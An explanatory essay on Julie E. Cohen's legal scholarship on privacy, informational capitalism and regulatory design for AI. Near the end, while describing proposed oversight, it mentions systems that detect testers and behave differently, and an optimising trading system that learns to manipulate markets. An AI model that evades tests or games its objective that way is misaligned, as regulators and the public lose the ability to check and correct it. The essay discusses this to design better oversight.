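# Julie E. Cohen on informational capitalism and the legal governance of AI

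## Who is Julie Cohen, and why does she say privacy cannot rest on individual consent?

Julie E. Cohen is an American legal scholar who studies how law and digital technology shape each other. She writes about copyright, surveillance, privacy and the regulation of informational capitalism. She uses this term, following the sociologist Manuel Castells, for an economy in which profit comes chiefly from producing, controlling and processing information, including data about people. In her 2019 book *Between Truth and Power*, she argues that legal rules helped to build that economy, which is now remaking the law. She has also argued for more than twenty years that asking individuals for permission does little to protect their privacy, and her recent proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) grow out of that argument.

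Cohen clerked for Judge Stephen Reinhardt of the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, then litigated intellectual property cases at the San Francisco firm McCutchen, Doyle, Brown & Enersen. She taught at the University of Pittsburgh before moving to Georgetown in 1999. According to Georgetown Law, she co-directs its Institute for Technology Law and Policy and sits on the advisory board of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group. Cohen also helps lead a project on rebuilding the institutions of the administrative state, the government agencies that make, apply and enforce detailed rules under powers the legislature gives them. She wants those agencies to do work that American law has mostly left to notice and consent, which allows a data practice once a firm has told people about it and they have agreed.

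### From copyright to automated control

Cohen came to privacy through copyright. In the mid-1990s publishers feared that readers would copy digital works without limit, and a new industry offered them "copyright management" software. In *A Right to Read Anonymously*, Cohen (1996) used one example purchase to show how far such software could go. A reader buys a collection of essays online. The seller records who she is and what she bought, and puts code into the file. Each time she opens an essay, the code reports which one to the seller. It also charges a further fee, with different rates for browsing, printing and taking an extract, and locks the essay until she pays. The seller can combine the resulting log of her interests with her other purchases and her posts in discussion groups, and then sell it.

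Cohen pointed out that tracking readers was a design choice and wasn't needed to stop piracy. A seller could accept anonymous digital cash, or delete the buyer's name once the payment cleared, and still block perfect second copies with the kind of control that American law already required in digital audio recorders. She argued that the First Amendment, which guarantees free speech, should also protect anonymous reading because reading is so closely tied to thought and speech. A bill then before Congress to protect copyright management systems might therefore be unconstitutional to the extent that it punished readers who only wanted to stay anonymous.

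Ten years later, in *Pervasively Distributed Copyright Enforcement*, Cohen (2006) described the same kind of control spread across a whole market. This regime drew its force mainly from "coordinated processes for authorizing flows of information", with rules built into devices and services, rather than from a central authority or people's own sense of right and wrong. The bodies that set technical standards increased its power. Cohen did not think the regime was certain to succeed, but she thought the sceptics dismissed it too quickly.

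Lawyers of that period described such things with the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's slogan "code is law", meaning that software can constrain people as a statute does, and often more completely. Cohen's copyright work fits the slogan only up to a point, because the essay seller's meter depends on a licence that puts a price on each reading, and the seller wanted a statute behind it as well. *Turning Privacy Inside Out* (Cohen, 2019) adds another limit. One might say that a park bench with dividers "regulates" the people who would like to sleep on it, but objects also enable people to do things and shape what they come to want, which talk of prohibition leaves out. Bar codes and card terminals leave no room for haggling in a supermarket, but shops adopted them for economic and cultural reasons, and anyone who wants different code has to deal with those reasons too.

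### Against property and against choice

In *Examined Lives*, Cohen (2000) criticised the theory behind protecting tracked readers by making them owners of their data, or at least letting them refuse. Opponents of privacy law were arguing that limits on data processing would upset settled ideas of property, restrict free choice, obstruct the rational use of information and infringe the processors' freedom of speech. Cohen replied that these arguments sound like defences of liberty but conceal political choices about who gets power over information and who bears the burdens. Under each argument, individuals become "objects of choices and trades made by others".

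She made the same argument the next year against the legal writer Jeffrey Rosen, whose book *The Unwanted Gaze* (2000) blamed the loss of privacy largely on prurience and moralising about sex. Cohen (2001), in *Privacy, Ideology, and Technology*, blamed money and a faith in prediction. Insurers want to estimate claims, lenders want to estimate defaults, and employers want to know who will be expensive. One more fact always seems to turn a guess into a forecast, so a firm never has enough data. Some forecasts are also self-fulfilling, because a person listed as a bad risk in every employer's records has no job in which to prove the records wrong.

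On this diagnosis, consent offers little protection, because the firms that want the data also write the terms. They license software and connected devices instead of selling them outright, and the licence makes data collection a condition of use. Cohen calls consent of this sort "fictional". She did not expect lawsuits to help either. In one case she cites, the court reasoned that personal information has value only in bulk, so no single customer could claim an injury. Privacy software worked against casual tracking, but much less well once the user became a paying customer. The property rights that already counted in these transactions belonged to the companies, and Cohen saw those rights as a barrier to public protection.

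### From the person to the surroundings

Until this point, Cohen had defended privacy as a condition of individual autonomy. She later counted her own early work among the theories she had outgrown, and this change matters for the case against consent.

Cohen (2008), in *Privacy, Visibility, Transparency, and Exposure*, began by criticizing American lawyers' common habit of treating a loss of privacy as a matter of being seen. Much surveillance sorts people without looking at them, and the sorting creates labels such as "at risk" or "soccer moms" rather than discovering them. Lawyers who equate privacy with not being seen also miss what Cohen calls an interest in avoiding or limiting exposure, which depends on how a space is built. People in a public square expect passers-by to see them, but they are far more exposed if cameras cover the square and a database attaches names to their faces.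 The design of online spaces also affects how exposed people are, and an individual visitor's consent does not change that design.

Cohen's 2012 book *Configuring the Networked Self* describes a "situated" user, who gets language, habits and wishes from other people and from the tools at hand, and pushes back against these influences through play, improvisation and lucky accidents. Liberal theory, as Cohen reads it, starts instead with a self that already knows its own mind and needs only protection from interference. The situated user depends on gaps between the systems that hold information about people. A traveller benefits, for example, because what she tells the stranger in the next seat does not normally reach her employer. Cohen uses the term "semantic discontinuity" for these incomplete links, which prevent anyone from assembling all the information into one picture.

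In *What Privacy Is For*, Cohen (2013) defines privacy, in words from her 2012 book, as an interest in "breathing room to engage in socially situated processes of boundary management". People are always adjusting how far to let others in, and they work out who they are by doing it. If the self forms gradually in this way, constant observation is not only unpleasant but also changes the person who does the choosing, so her later agreement is weak evidence that the observation was harmless.

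Cohen worried in particular about modulation, in which a firm keeps adjusting what it watches and what it shows according to a person's behaviour, by a logic that the person does not control. The firm tailors search results, prices and advertisements to people's existing inclinations and nudges those inclinations in profitable directions. People often like this, so she thinks the image of Big Brother is misleading. But she also thinks that self-government needs citizens who are sometimes uncomfortable, and modulation keeps them comfortable. She accepts that governments need some knowledge of their people, and she leaves open whether national security might justify more surveillance.

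William Simon, writing in the *Boston Review*, objects to this way of thinking about social pressure. He cites a line from *Examined Lives* in which Cohen warns that pervasive monitoring will "incline choices toward the bland". It reminds him of the philosopher Michel Foucault, whose idea of power was vague enough to make almost any social influence seem sinister. Simon says such pressures may be benign. His objection is stronger against *Examined Lives*, published in 2000, than against the later work, where Cohen accepts that other people shape everyone and asks only how tight the constraints are and whose purposes they serve. It still exposes a weakness, because her claim that modulation blunts citizens' judgement rests mainly on social theory, and she doesn't measure how large the effect is.

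By 2019 Cohen was treating privacy as a property of environments. She borrows the term "affordance" from the psychologist James Gibson, who used it for what an environment makes possible for a creature in it, as a meadow allows walking and a lake allows swimming. A phone can make tracking possible while burying the private settings in its menus. A right to privacy then becomes a demand about how technology is built. Designers would have to limit how far data can travel between devices and applications, a requirement she compares to environmental rules that mandate low-flow showerheads. Firms would also have to answer to their users collectively for how they make people legible. She responds to the charge of paternalism by arguing that seamless data collection already determines what people can choose, so a design that interrupts it is not obviously more paternalistic.

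### The user who said no

*How (Not) to Write a Privacy Law* (2021), Cohen's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, examines privacy bills before the US Congress. Proposals from Representative Anna Eshoo and Senator Edward Markey would require firms to ask before collecting data, while proposals from Senators Ron Wyden and Marsha Blackburn would let firms collect it until the user objects. Cohen finds that both approaches give each person a right of control that they can choose to waive, but leave unchanged how companies handle data behind the screen. Users can choose among preset options on a dashboard, but they cannot change the contracts and software through which their data passes from company to company, or stop those companies from inferring facts they declined to supply.

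An example with invented figures shows how this happens. A grocery chain asks a million customers to let it track their web browsing. Only 50,000 agree, and Maria is not among them. The browsing records show that 2 per cent of the 50,000 are behind on a loan. The chain also knows what they buy. At the end of the month, 60 per cent of those in arrears switch to small baskets of the cheapest brands, compared with 3 per cent of the others. This means that 1.2 per cent of the 50,000 make the switch and are in arrears, while about 2.9 per cent make it and are not, so about 29 per cent of those who switch are behind on a loan. Maria's loyalty card shows the same switch, so the chain raises its estimate that she is behind on a loan from 2 per cent to about 29 per cent, without having seen any of her browsing.

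Her refusal worked as the law intended, but a lender who buys the score can still turn her down. Agreeing and then changing her mind might not have helped either. The Knight Institute essay points out that it is unclear what withdrawing consent means for a model already trained on the data. Banning a particular use of data has a similar problem. Cohen notes that a system barred from considering race can infer it from media habits or purchases of hair products.

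The example depends on the loyalty card, because the chain can only guess the average for someone who leaves no trace at all. The guess may also be wrong, because people who accept tracking may differ from people who refuse it. More accurate guesses would not satisfy Cohen, who objects to treating people as collections of data points even when the data favour them.

Supporters of data ownership have a serious reply. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in *Selling Your Data without Selling Your Soul* that people need control over their own information to live autonomous lives, and that property rights would let them withhold it or earn money from it while the common law adapts case by case. *Property, Privacy, and Personal Data* is more guarded. It rejects unregulated trade but holds that a suitably limited form of property can address privacy concerns. Both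 draw on an old argument, which Cohen states fairly, that owners have reason to look after what they own, that they can bargain with one another if they need to act together, and that collective rule-making is expensive.

In the Knight Institute essay, Cohen grants that relying on individual consent makes some sense when two parties deal directly with each other, as with access to land or consent to medical treatment. She says it has failed wherever the decision affects other people, as in land-use planning and the ethics of medical research. Maria's case is of the second kind because the 50,000 people's agreement harms her, and whatever price they accept for their data does not account for that harm.

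Cohen is equally doubtful about data cooperatives, in which users would pool their rights and bargain as a group. Her weaker objection is that none existed when she wrote, which is true of any institution before it is first created. Her stronger objection is that shared governance works best in small, fairly uniform communities whose resource has clear boundaries, and personal data meets none of these conditions. In Europe, where the law often requires consent, smaller firms jointly offer standard consent panels that pass a user's single click to every member firm. Cohen calls consent under such arrangements a fig leaf.

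*Beyond Data Ownership* takes a middle position. It shares the worry about treating data as property, because companies that do not face the losses they cause will take more risks with people's data, but it would keep consent rules and add accountability after the fact. Cohen could probably accept much of this. She objects to consent as the principal means of governing data, and her argument does not require a law that forbids firms to ask for it.

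### What she asks for instead

Cohen also thinks it is not enough to replace consent with broader duties, such as the trustee-like duties of loyalty and care that some reformers want firms to owe their users. Her Knight Institute essay uses the example of an office chair. The chair's owner trusts it not to collapse, but when it does, manufacturing specifications are more useful than talk of the owner's relationship with the manufacturer. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires data protection "by design" but does not specify which designs qualify, and regulators fall back on complaints about faulty disclosure. Most of the American bills also relied on the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, without lifting the limits on its powers or adding to its very small resources.

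Cohen wants a regulator that sets concrete requirements for design and operation. It would borrow design rules from consumer finance, and audits and stress tests from banking supervision. The private auditors who now do much of the checking would have to answer to it, and both the regulator and the firms would have to work more openly. She thought Senator Sherrod Brown's draft Data Accountability and Transparency Act came close to the right idea. It would have banned some uses of personal data outright and put the testing of automated decision systems under public supervision.

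Cohen says her proposed design rules would need stronger enforcement. The largest fine the Federal Trade Commission had ever imposed, $5 billion on Facebook after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, equaled a month of the company's earnings by her estimate. She proposes that platforms police the smaller companies that depend on them, starting with the software kits that carry data out of other firms' apps. Platforms here are the intermediaries that set the terms on which others trade or speak and that collect data in the process. Firms that break the design rules would hand over the profits, part of which would fund oversight, and senior executives and directors would be personally liable for undermining that oversight. Each of these ideas had already appeared in at least one bill, and Cohen reports that Washington insiders met them with mockery or an awkward silence.

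## How, in her account, does law build the information economy?

The privacy bills that Cohen reviewed in 2021 would have restrained firms that were already rich and powerful. *Between Truth and Power*, published two years earlier, explains how those firms gained their power. *Introduction* (Cohen, 2018), an essay partly adapted from the book's opening, argues that engineers can configure information technology in many ways, and that people with money and an interest in the result can influence the choice. These people can also reshape legal institutions by fighting over what counts as normal business and what counts as harm. The essay therefore rejects two stories that were popular at the time, because both treat technology as an irresistible force and law as an "immovable object". In one, networked technology will solve humanity's problems if lawyers get out of its way. In the other, untraceable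 currencies and unaccountable machines will destroy the rule of law.

Her thesis has two halves, each covered in its own part of the book. The first is that firms use legal rules on property, contract, liability and speech to make markets and private power, a process she calls legal construction. The second is that the courts, agencies and international bodies that deal with these firms change as this happens. In *Law for the Platform Economy*, Cohen (2017) attributes these unplanned developments to the "ordinary, uncoordinated but self-interested efforts" of companies and the lawyers and lobbyists they employ.

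### From land and labour to data

Cohen takes her model from the political economist Karl Polanyi. In *The Great Transformation* (1944), Polanyi described how industrial capitalism turned land, labour and money into commodities. Nobody produces these for sale, so treating them as goods with a price required new ideas and new rules. Trade that had followed local custom moved into "the market", which people came to see as a mechanism that ran itself. The harm to people eventually provoked what Polanyi called a countermovement, in which governments restrained markets through regulation.

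Cohen sees three similar changes under way: intangible things are becoming property; land, labour and money are turning into data; and buying and selling are moving from markets to platforms. *The Law of Informational Capitalism*, Amy Kapczynski's long review of Cohen's book in the *Yale Law Journal* (2020), sets out many of its examples. American law came to let corporations own patents and copyrights and control what their employees created. Looser rules on licensing trademarks let McDonald's direct its franchisees' work in detail while denying that it employed their staff. Uber and TaskRabbit break jobs into separate recorded tasks. Looser rules on recording mortgages let financiers trade them quickly.

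The third change matters most to Cohen because a platform is a company with its own aims, whereas the market in Polanyi's story is an abstraction. She also adds personal data as a fourth factor of production, alongside land, labour and money.

To explain how firms obtain that data, she borrows a scheme that the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld published in 1913. Hohfeld noticed that lawyers use "right" for several different legal relations. A right in the strict sense lets its holder demand that others respect it. A privilege lets its holder do something without anyone else having a right to object. An immunity protects its holder from legal claims or powers that would otherwise apply. People debating data tend to ask who holds the property right, and they usually answer that nobody does. Cohen thinks the privileges and immunities have been at least as valuable to the firms.

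### Free for the taking

Suppose a weather app on Ana's phone records her location every few minutes, including when she is outside a clinic. Nobody owns that fact, because copyright does not cover facts. In Cohen's account, the law already favours the company. Unless a particular statute provides otherwise, the company may collect and use the fact, and Ana has no right to object. Most American privacy statutes cover a single sector, and most allow collection with consent.

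Cohen (2018), in *The Biopolitical Public Domain*, compares this arrangement to the public domain in copyright, the stock of works and ideas that anyone may reuse. "Biopolitical" is Foucault's term for power over the life of whole populations. Calling personal data a public domain makes the data seem available for firms to use freely. It also makes them seem "raw", so that whoever processes them appears to create their value and to deserve legal protection for the result.

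Cohen finds the same reasoning in the case of John Moore, a leukaemia patient who in 1984 sued the University of California and his doctor over a patented cell line developed from the spleen they had removed. California's Supreme Court rejected his property claim, though it let him sue for lack of informed consent. Cohen points out that the ruling kept only Moore out of the trade in his cells, although law teachers often present it as proof that judges can keep the human body out of commerce. The court assumed that researchers should have patents on what they made from his cells, and it worried that claims like his would hold up innovation. Kapczynski adds that the judges could have followed an approach described in a dissenting opinion, protecting researchers who knew nothing of how the cells were obtained while still allowing a claim against the people who took them.

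The word "raw" is also misleading. Cohen compares personal data to the grain varieties that industrial farmers grow because machines can harvest them. Ana's movements exist as a series of coordinates only because engineers designed the phone and the app to record them. The parallel with Polanyi is loose here, since no one designed land to be sold, but the difference helps Cohen's argument, because companies that cultivate data cannot easily claim to have simply found them.

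### Access in exchange for data

Ana's app reaches her through a platform, the phone's operating system. Cohen compares such platforms with the Sears, Roebuck catalogue, which gave manufacturers access to customers across the United States around 1900. Many manufacturers refused to sell through Sears, and they could still live on local trade. But an app developer who refuses the dominant platforms' terms may reach no customers.

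A platform deals separately with each group that needs it, so it can set different terms for each. It can charge Ana nothing and make its money from advertisers who want to reach her when she is near their shops. Cohen accepts that users get something they value. But she objects that Ana cannot negotiate the terms of use and that the software enforces many of them automatically, so the contract works more like a regulation.

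Platforms also use contracts to keep the data they collect out of other companies' hands. In Cohen's example, Facebook sells advertisers precisely targeted placement but never gives them the underlying data or algorithms. An advertiser can pay to reach people like Ana without learning where any of them has been. Facebook therefore gets most of the benefits of owning the data, although no statute gives it ownership. Platforms also protect this position by controlling the technical points through which everyone else has to pass.

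Kapczynski thinks Cohen leaves out part of the legal history here. Courts had to accept that a click on a screen could make a binding contract, and trade-secret law had to expand. An influential American definition from 1939 covered processes and devices in continuous use in a business. The model statute of 1979 covered almost any information that is valuable because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to protect. Congress added a federal trade-secrets statute in 2016. Under definitions this broad, a company could argue that its log of Ana's movements is a trade secret.

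If Ana learns about the log and wants to sue, the terms of use will probably require private arbitration and bar her from joining a class action, and American courts have become more willing to enforce such clauses. If a former partner posts her whereabouts on a social network, section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects the network, because it shields online services from liability for what their users say. Courts have applied it even where the service knew of the harm and left the post up. But a 2010 survey by the legal scholar David Ardia, which Cohen cites, found that roughly a third of the claims in litigated cases survived a section 230 defence.

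### Selling data as speech

If Ana's state bans the sale of location data for marketing, the company can argue that selling information is speech and that the ban violates the First Amendment. For most of American history this argument would have failed, because courts treated rules about commercial communication as rules about commerce. In the 1970s the Supreme Court began to give commercial speech some protection, but a state could still regulate it if it had a substantial reason and tailored the rule to it.

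Cohen describes how firms have tried to get past that standard by invoking other parts of First Amendment doctrine, which require a much stronger justification for laws that single out certain content or speakers. Any privacy law has to specify which information it covers and which businesses must obey it, so this reasoning makes a privacy law suspect for defining its scope. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court used this reasoning to strike down a Vermont statute that stopped drug companies from using records of doctors' prescriptions in their marketing.

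Cohen's 2015 article *The Zombie First Amendment* describes a related inconsistency. Platforms present themselves both as speakers and as mere carriers of other people's speech, and courts have largely accepted both descriptions. A search engine company avoids liability for the content of the pages it ranks because ranking them does not make it their publisher, and it avoids regulation because the ranking counts as its own speech.

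Defenders of this doctrine have a real concern. The law professor Eugene Volokh has argued that a right to information privacy can become a right to stop other people from talking about you. A newspaper that reports a senator's visits to a lobbyist is also publishing location data, and a law broad enough to cover Ana's app might also cover the newspaper. Kapczynski answers that the First Amendment protects speech so that citizens can govern themselves, and that a program that operates antilock brakes contributes nothing to public opinion. She admits that search rankings are a closer case. Her test of purpose would protect the newspaper and allow regulation of the sale of Ana's coordinates, though judges would have to decide many less clear cases.

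Around 2001, Cohen herself was a lead author of a brief by law professors in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, which argued that a ban on software for breaking copy protection restricted speech. The appeals court agreed that software is speech but upheld the ban. Kapczynski, who says she moved in the same circles and used some of the same language, thinks advocates of an open internet helped create doctrines that companies such as Google later found useful.

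### Courts, standards and rights

The second half of Cohen's thesis concerns what happens to legal institutions as the information economy develops. Cohen had already noted in her early work on privacy how hard it is for a single customer to prove an injury. Ana, for example, may never learn which insurer or lender used her data. In *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff needs a concrete harm even where Congress has created the right to sue. Cohen connects the difficulty of proving harm to the idea of data as free raw material. If firms have a privilege to collect data, collection is part of ordinary life, and a complaint about it sounds like a complaint about modern technology in general.

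In cases that survive this test, companies argue that nobody can identify the affected customers precisely enough to form a class, and judges have hesitated to order disclosures that would show where the data went. Settlements have changed little. Facebook agreed to pay $9.5 million over Beacon, a service that turned users' posts into advertisements, and Google paid $8.5 million over Buzz, which filled public profiles with people's Gmail contacts. Both sums were tiny per person affected. Facebook closed Beacon but later turned users' "likes" into advertisements.

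Some of the important rules now come from trade negotiations and internet standards bodies rather than national legislatures and courts. Platforms take part in both under their own names. Cohen calls the largest platforms emerging sovereigns, with virtual territories, populations in the billions and something like a diplomatic service. Denmark announced in 2017 that it would send them an ambassador. The law professor Anupam Chander had rejected the comparison several years earlier, arguing that virtual territory does not count and that people can leave Facebook. Cohen replies that leaving has become difficult and that users must obey the platform's rules while they stay. Her reply shows that platforms govern people, but not that they are sovereign. States can still fine platforms or break them up, and the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in the year her article appeared.

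Fundamental rights have come to depend on engineering, because constitutions mostly restrain governments, while a private company decides what data Ana's phone collects. After Edward Snowden disclosed American surveillance in 2013, several companies encrypted their customers' messages. Encryption hides what Ana writes, but the platform can still see her location, and its business depends more on what she does than on what she writes. A government can then demand the platform's records. When Congress restricted the bulk collection of telephone records in 2015, it relied on the phone companies to continue keeping them.

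The legal theorist Mireille Hildebrandt gives a more general reason to worry about rights that depend on design. As Kapczynski summarises her, regulation by technology differs from regulation by law because no democratic body writes it, people often cannot disobey it, and they can rarely contest it in court. Ana could break a law against visiting the clinic and then defend herself before a judge. If her phone has no setting that turns off the record, she has no rule to break and no way to argue her case in court. Cohen's work complicates this contrast, because law itself, through contracts, trade secrets and immunities, helps keep the phone's design out of court.

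### Zuboff and the question of lawlessness

Many readers met these questions through another book published in 2019, *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* by Shoshana Zuboff, an emerita professor at Harvard Business School. Zuboff starts with Google's discovery, around 2002, that data left over from searches could predict which advertisements people would click. Better predictions required more data, so Google and its imitators extended their data collection from the web to phones, homes and cars, and then began to steer the behaviour they were predicting. Zuboff thinks the law did not yet cover what they were doing, and she lists "lawlessness" among the reasons they succeeded.

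Kapczynski prefers Cohen's explanation. Letting the first company to arrive take the data is itself a legal rule, and courts enforce the contracts and trade secrets that protect what it takes. Cohen made a similar point in her short review of Zuboff. The disagreement is partly about words, since Zuboff may only mean that no one owned the data, and she does briefly discuss section 230 and the First Amendment. But it also affects what reformers must do. If the problem is an absence of law, a legislature can pass a privacy statute. If existing law supports the companies, arbitration clauses, the rules on injury and the *Sorrell* decision will obstruct the new statute, and reformers will have to change those too.

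Zuboff and Cohen also fear different things. Zuboff most fears control over the mind, and she would prefer a capitalism of companies like Apple that serve customers without harvesting their data. Kapczynski objects that this leaves out monopoly, working conditions and the unequal effects of surveillance on the poor, all of which fit within Cohen's wider idea of informational capitalism. She also doubts that companies can steer people's behavior very well. In the most significant study she cites, companies had to target about 7,700 people to gain one extra purchase, and later critics thought even that overstated the effect. This evidence also weakens Cohen's warnings about modulation, but most of her argument would stand even if targeted advertising hardly worked.

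Kapczynski places Cohen in the law and political economy movement, whose members study how legal rules distribute power and reject the idea that the economy runs by its own laws. They build on early twentieth-century legal realists such as Robert Hale, who argued that each side of a market bargain coerces the other with a legally backed threat to withhold what it owns.

### Is there room for reform?

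Kapczynski praises the book but finds it extremely dense and notes that Cohen never defines power. Her main criticism is that Cohen explains how law creates private power but says too little about how law protects that power from voters. Kapczynski calls this protection "encasement" and finds it in three places. The first is the free-speech doctrine already described. The second is the constitutional rule that the government must pay for property it takes. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can count as such property, and in 2002 a federal appeals court used that principle to strike down a Massachusetts law on disclosing cigarette ingredients. A state that forced Ana's weather company to publish its methods could face the same challenge. The third is trade law. The 2018 agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada bars its members from requiring companies to keep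 data on local servers, a requirement Canada had imposed for some sensitive records.

These barriers make reform harder than Cohen's emphasis on the flexibility of law might suggest. And if well-funded parties shape every institution they deal with, as her account holds, they will presumably shape the reforms too. One of her examples is Google, which fought the European ruling that lets people ask search engines to remove certain links to pages about them. Google then set up its own procedure for handling the requests, and so gained a new power to decide what people can find. Told this way, a defeat for the platforms can look much like a victory. An account that fits any outcome is hard to test, and it gives reformers little help in choosing between proposals.

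*Biopolitical Opportunities*, an essay written in response to the book, is more hopeful. It proposes that governments use the data that companies now extract for profit to pursue fairness, equality and distributive justice. A city could, for instance, use records like Ana's to find districts with no clinic nearby. But the same records would show the city who visits its existing clinics, and Cohen warns that networks built to harvest data also make it easy for governments to take that data.

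Cohen does not predict whether the information economy will provoke a countermovement like the one Polanyi described. In 2017 she wrote that this was "yet to be seen," and she devoted the book's final chapter to the subject. Her best evidence that reform is possible comes from copyright. When film and music companies sued platforms, judges examined in detail how the platforms worked, although the platforms won many of the reported cases. The technology was no simpler than a weather app, so complexity alone cannot explain why privacy suits fail. The copyright owners had clear statutory rights, expected to be back in court, and had enough money to keep going; Viacom's case against Google over YouTube lasted seven years. People in Ana's position have none of these advantages, but a public agency with good investigators and a clear mandate could have all of them.

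## Why does she think risk management and today's agencies cannot govern AI, and what would replace them?

Cohen does not think today's agencies are ready to govern the information economy. Cohen (2016) argued in *The Regulatory State in the Information Age* that regulators had inherited their methods from the industrial economy and would have to learn to handle three new problems. "Platform power" lets a company use technical protocols to link markets that look separate or to limit who takes part in them. "Infoglut" is a flow of information too large for anyone to absorb. A "systemic threat" is a "nascent, probabilistically-defined harm to be realized at some point in the future".

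Systemic threats matter most for AI. An inspector can measure the smoke from a chimney, but nobody can measure the damage from an accident that may never happen. A regulator that waits for proof of harm acts too late, but to act sooner it has to rely on a forecast, and the model behind that forecast may belong to the company it regulates.

Risk-based regulation scales duties to the estimated likelihood and severity of harm, and often leaves firms to assess and document that risk themselves. Cohen does not reject it outright, but in 2016 she worried that networks of professional and technical experts were setting the standards informally, through a process that outsiders could not see and industry could easily capture.

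She developed this criticism with the law professor Ari Waldman in *Framing Regulatory Managerialism as an Object of Study and Strategic Displacement* (2023). The paper examines regulatory managerialism, which means running regulation with business management methods such as internal compliance programmes, audits, metrics and outsourcing. About 25 years earlier, scholars had noticed agencies issuing guidance instead of binding rules, negotiating instead of suing, and leaving much of the work to private partners. Some admired this approach as flexible, while sceptics called it an abdication. Cohen and Waldman think both groups paid too little attention to the management techniques. But they also think returning to older methods "is not a realistic option", because those methods suited the harms of an industrial society.

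Law professor Jodi Short, who later co-signed some of Cohen's proposals, argues that business techniques often work badly in government and feed hostility to it, according to The Regulatory Review's *Against Regulatory Gaslighting* (2024). The case for outsourcing is that agencies have small budgets. *Reclaiming Regulatory Intermediation for the Public* accepts that private intermediaries let agencies do more than they could alone, but warns that relying on them gradually weakens public values.

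### Why agencies fall behind

Since 2024 Cohen has worked on an alternative with Paul Ohm, Meg Leta Jones and others at Georgetown. Their Redesigning the Governance Stack project has produced six papers. Georgetown Law's *Redesigning the Governance Stack Project* summarises one paper on how government buys and builds its own software, and another on involving the public from setting the agenda to enforcement. The other four, on policymaking, monitoring, legitimacy and enforcement, contain most of the material relevant to AI companies.

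In *Designing Policymaking Mechanisms for Regulatory Dynamism*, Cohen, Edwards and colleagues (2025) first criticize the cost-benefit tests that federal agencies must apply to proposed rules. These tests, they argue, treat the market as the normal state of things and regulation as a burden on it. A website that makes subscriptions hard to cancel is efficient for its owner, but its customers bear the cost.

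Agencies also take a long time to make rules. The authors put the average at four years, a figure from a 2009 report by the Government Accountability Office, the federal audit office. The 16 rules it studied took between about one year and nearly 14. That sample is small and old, but Caputo (2026) gives a more recent example in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*. Changing one number in the air-quality standard for fine particles took three years, drew 700,000 comments and needed a 200-page preamble. Companies can add to the delay by secretly organising mass comments or by using their own comments to prepare a lawsuit.

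Companies have to turn a rule such as "don't discriminate" into software. Agencies rarely have the staff to check how companies do this, and the private auditors and consultants who step in have their own incentives, so the work can become box-ticking.

Machine learning adds a difficulty because a system that optimises for one result may work around any obstacle to it. Cohen, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Rebooting Administrative Enforcement for the Information Economy*, give the example of a trading system that learns to maximise returns and begins manipulating the market without anyone intending it. A ban on manipulation specifies what the company must avoid but not which part of the system to change.

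### Rules with adjustable settings

The authors want regulators to work more like software developers, who try something, measure the result and adjust. This resembles the management methods they criticize, except that a public body would choose the goal.

One tool is a limit on the flow of data. A regulator could cap how often people may forward a message, observe the effects and adjust the cap without starting a new rulemaking. It could also require phones to keep location records on the device. Such limits can create a governance seam, a deliberate break between parts of a digital system where a regulator can inspect or intervene, much as customs officers inspect goods at a border. Cohen and colleagues expect limits that ignore the content of messages to survive First Amendment challenges more easily. A rule that singled out location data would still have to overcome the *Sorrell* decision.

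Design requirements would replace some of the Federal Trade Commission's case-by-case lawsuits over deceptive websites. After testing a rule on a small scale, the agency could specify, for instance, how many clicks a customer should need to complete a task. It could also set requirements for the connections between systems that users never see.

The authors propose that complex systems undergo continuous adversarial testing, in which testers keep trying to make them fail. A company would have to notify regulators before launching a system, using it in a new way or changing it significantly. Government experts and approved outside researchers would then have time to test it. Passing would not count as an endorsement, and the tests would continue after release.

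Another tool comes from medical ethics, where researchers usually need a review board's permission to experiment on people. But platforms constantly experiment on their users and adjust their systems in response. Under the proposal, companies would register these experiments and the settings that guide their optimisation. Regulators could limit or stop them, and the largest platforms would have to keep control groups for comparison. Of all the tools, this one most directly addresses systems that work around rules, because it lets a regulator change what those systems maximise.

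The authors propose what they call a policy sandbox, a trial regime of stricter oversight that the regulator can adjust. In an ordinary regulatory sandbox, by contrast, an agency relaxes its rules so that a company can try something new. Congress would have to authorise the policy sandbox first, and the agency could not hand control to a contractor or an industry committee. Some systems would also need a licence, as new drugs, aircraft designs and nuclear reactors do, and large language models might have their own licensing regime. The authors admit that licensing can be slow and imperfect, but write that "it is worth proceeding with some caution" where the risks are systemic and potentially very high.

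All these tools depend on what regulators can see. Cohen, Dvoskin and colleagues describe three levels of access in *Regulatory Monitoring in the Information Economy* (2024). At the lowest, an agency sends test inputs to a system and studies the outputs. At the next, it obtains code, training data, model weights and records of models the company trained but did not use. At the highest, it gets everything it needs to repeat the training or reproduce the outputs. They would reserve this level for cases such as voting machines, power grids and companies that have already cheated a regulator.

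Testing from outside can fail if the system detects the tester. Uber used analytics to identify city transport officials and refuse their ride requests, and some computer viruses behave differently inside a test environment. Cohen and colleagues would therefore forbid companies to evade tests and give regulators inside access. They would also have agencies assign auditors at random and pay them from industry fees, so that companies could not choose lenient ones. A new federal board would develop testing methods for other agencies and could place permanent supervisors inside the most important platforms.

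### Acting on a forecast

In *Legitimacy and Accountability in the Information-Era Administrative State*, Cohen, Edwards and colleagues (2026) explain how an agency could act before harm occurs. Congress would name a threat, such as the effect of very large data centres on energy and water. The agency would choose indicators, monitor them and act on "reasonable projections of future (or already emerging) harm or systemic instability". Once an indicator crossed a threshold, the agency would identify the technologies and companies involved and demand information from the companies. It could then order design changes or require approval before new products went on sale.

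The authors compare this to the Federal Reserve, which monitors economic data and adjusts interest rates. Their agency would also consider the concerns of a significant minority of experts. It would put a "precautionary thumb on the scale" for rare catastrophes, even if models based on past events gave them a low probability. Courts would defer to its interpretation of the evidence, provided it had considered the severity of the harm and chosen a proportionate response.

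This and the proposed testing are both risk regulation by any ordinary definition, because they depend on estimates of what might go wrong and place the heaviest duties on the largest or most dangerous systems. They differ from managerial risk regulation in that a public agency makes the estimates, can act without a full cost-benefit case, and can order changes that a company cannot satisfy with paperwork.

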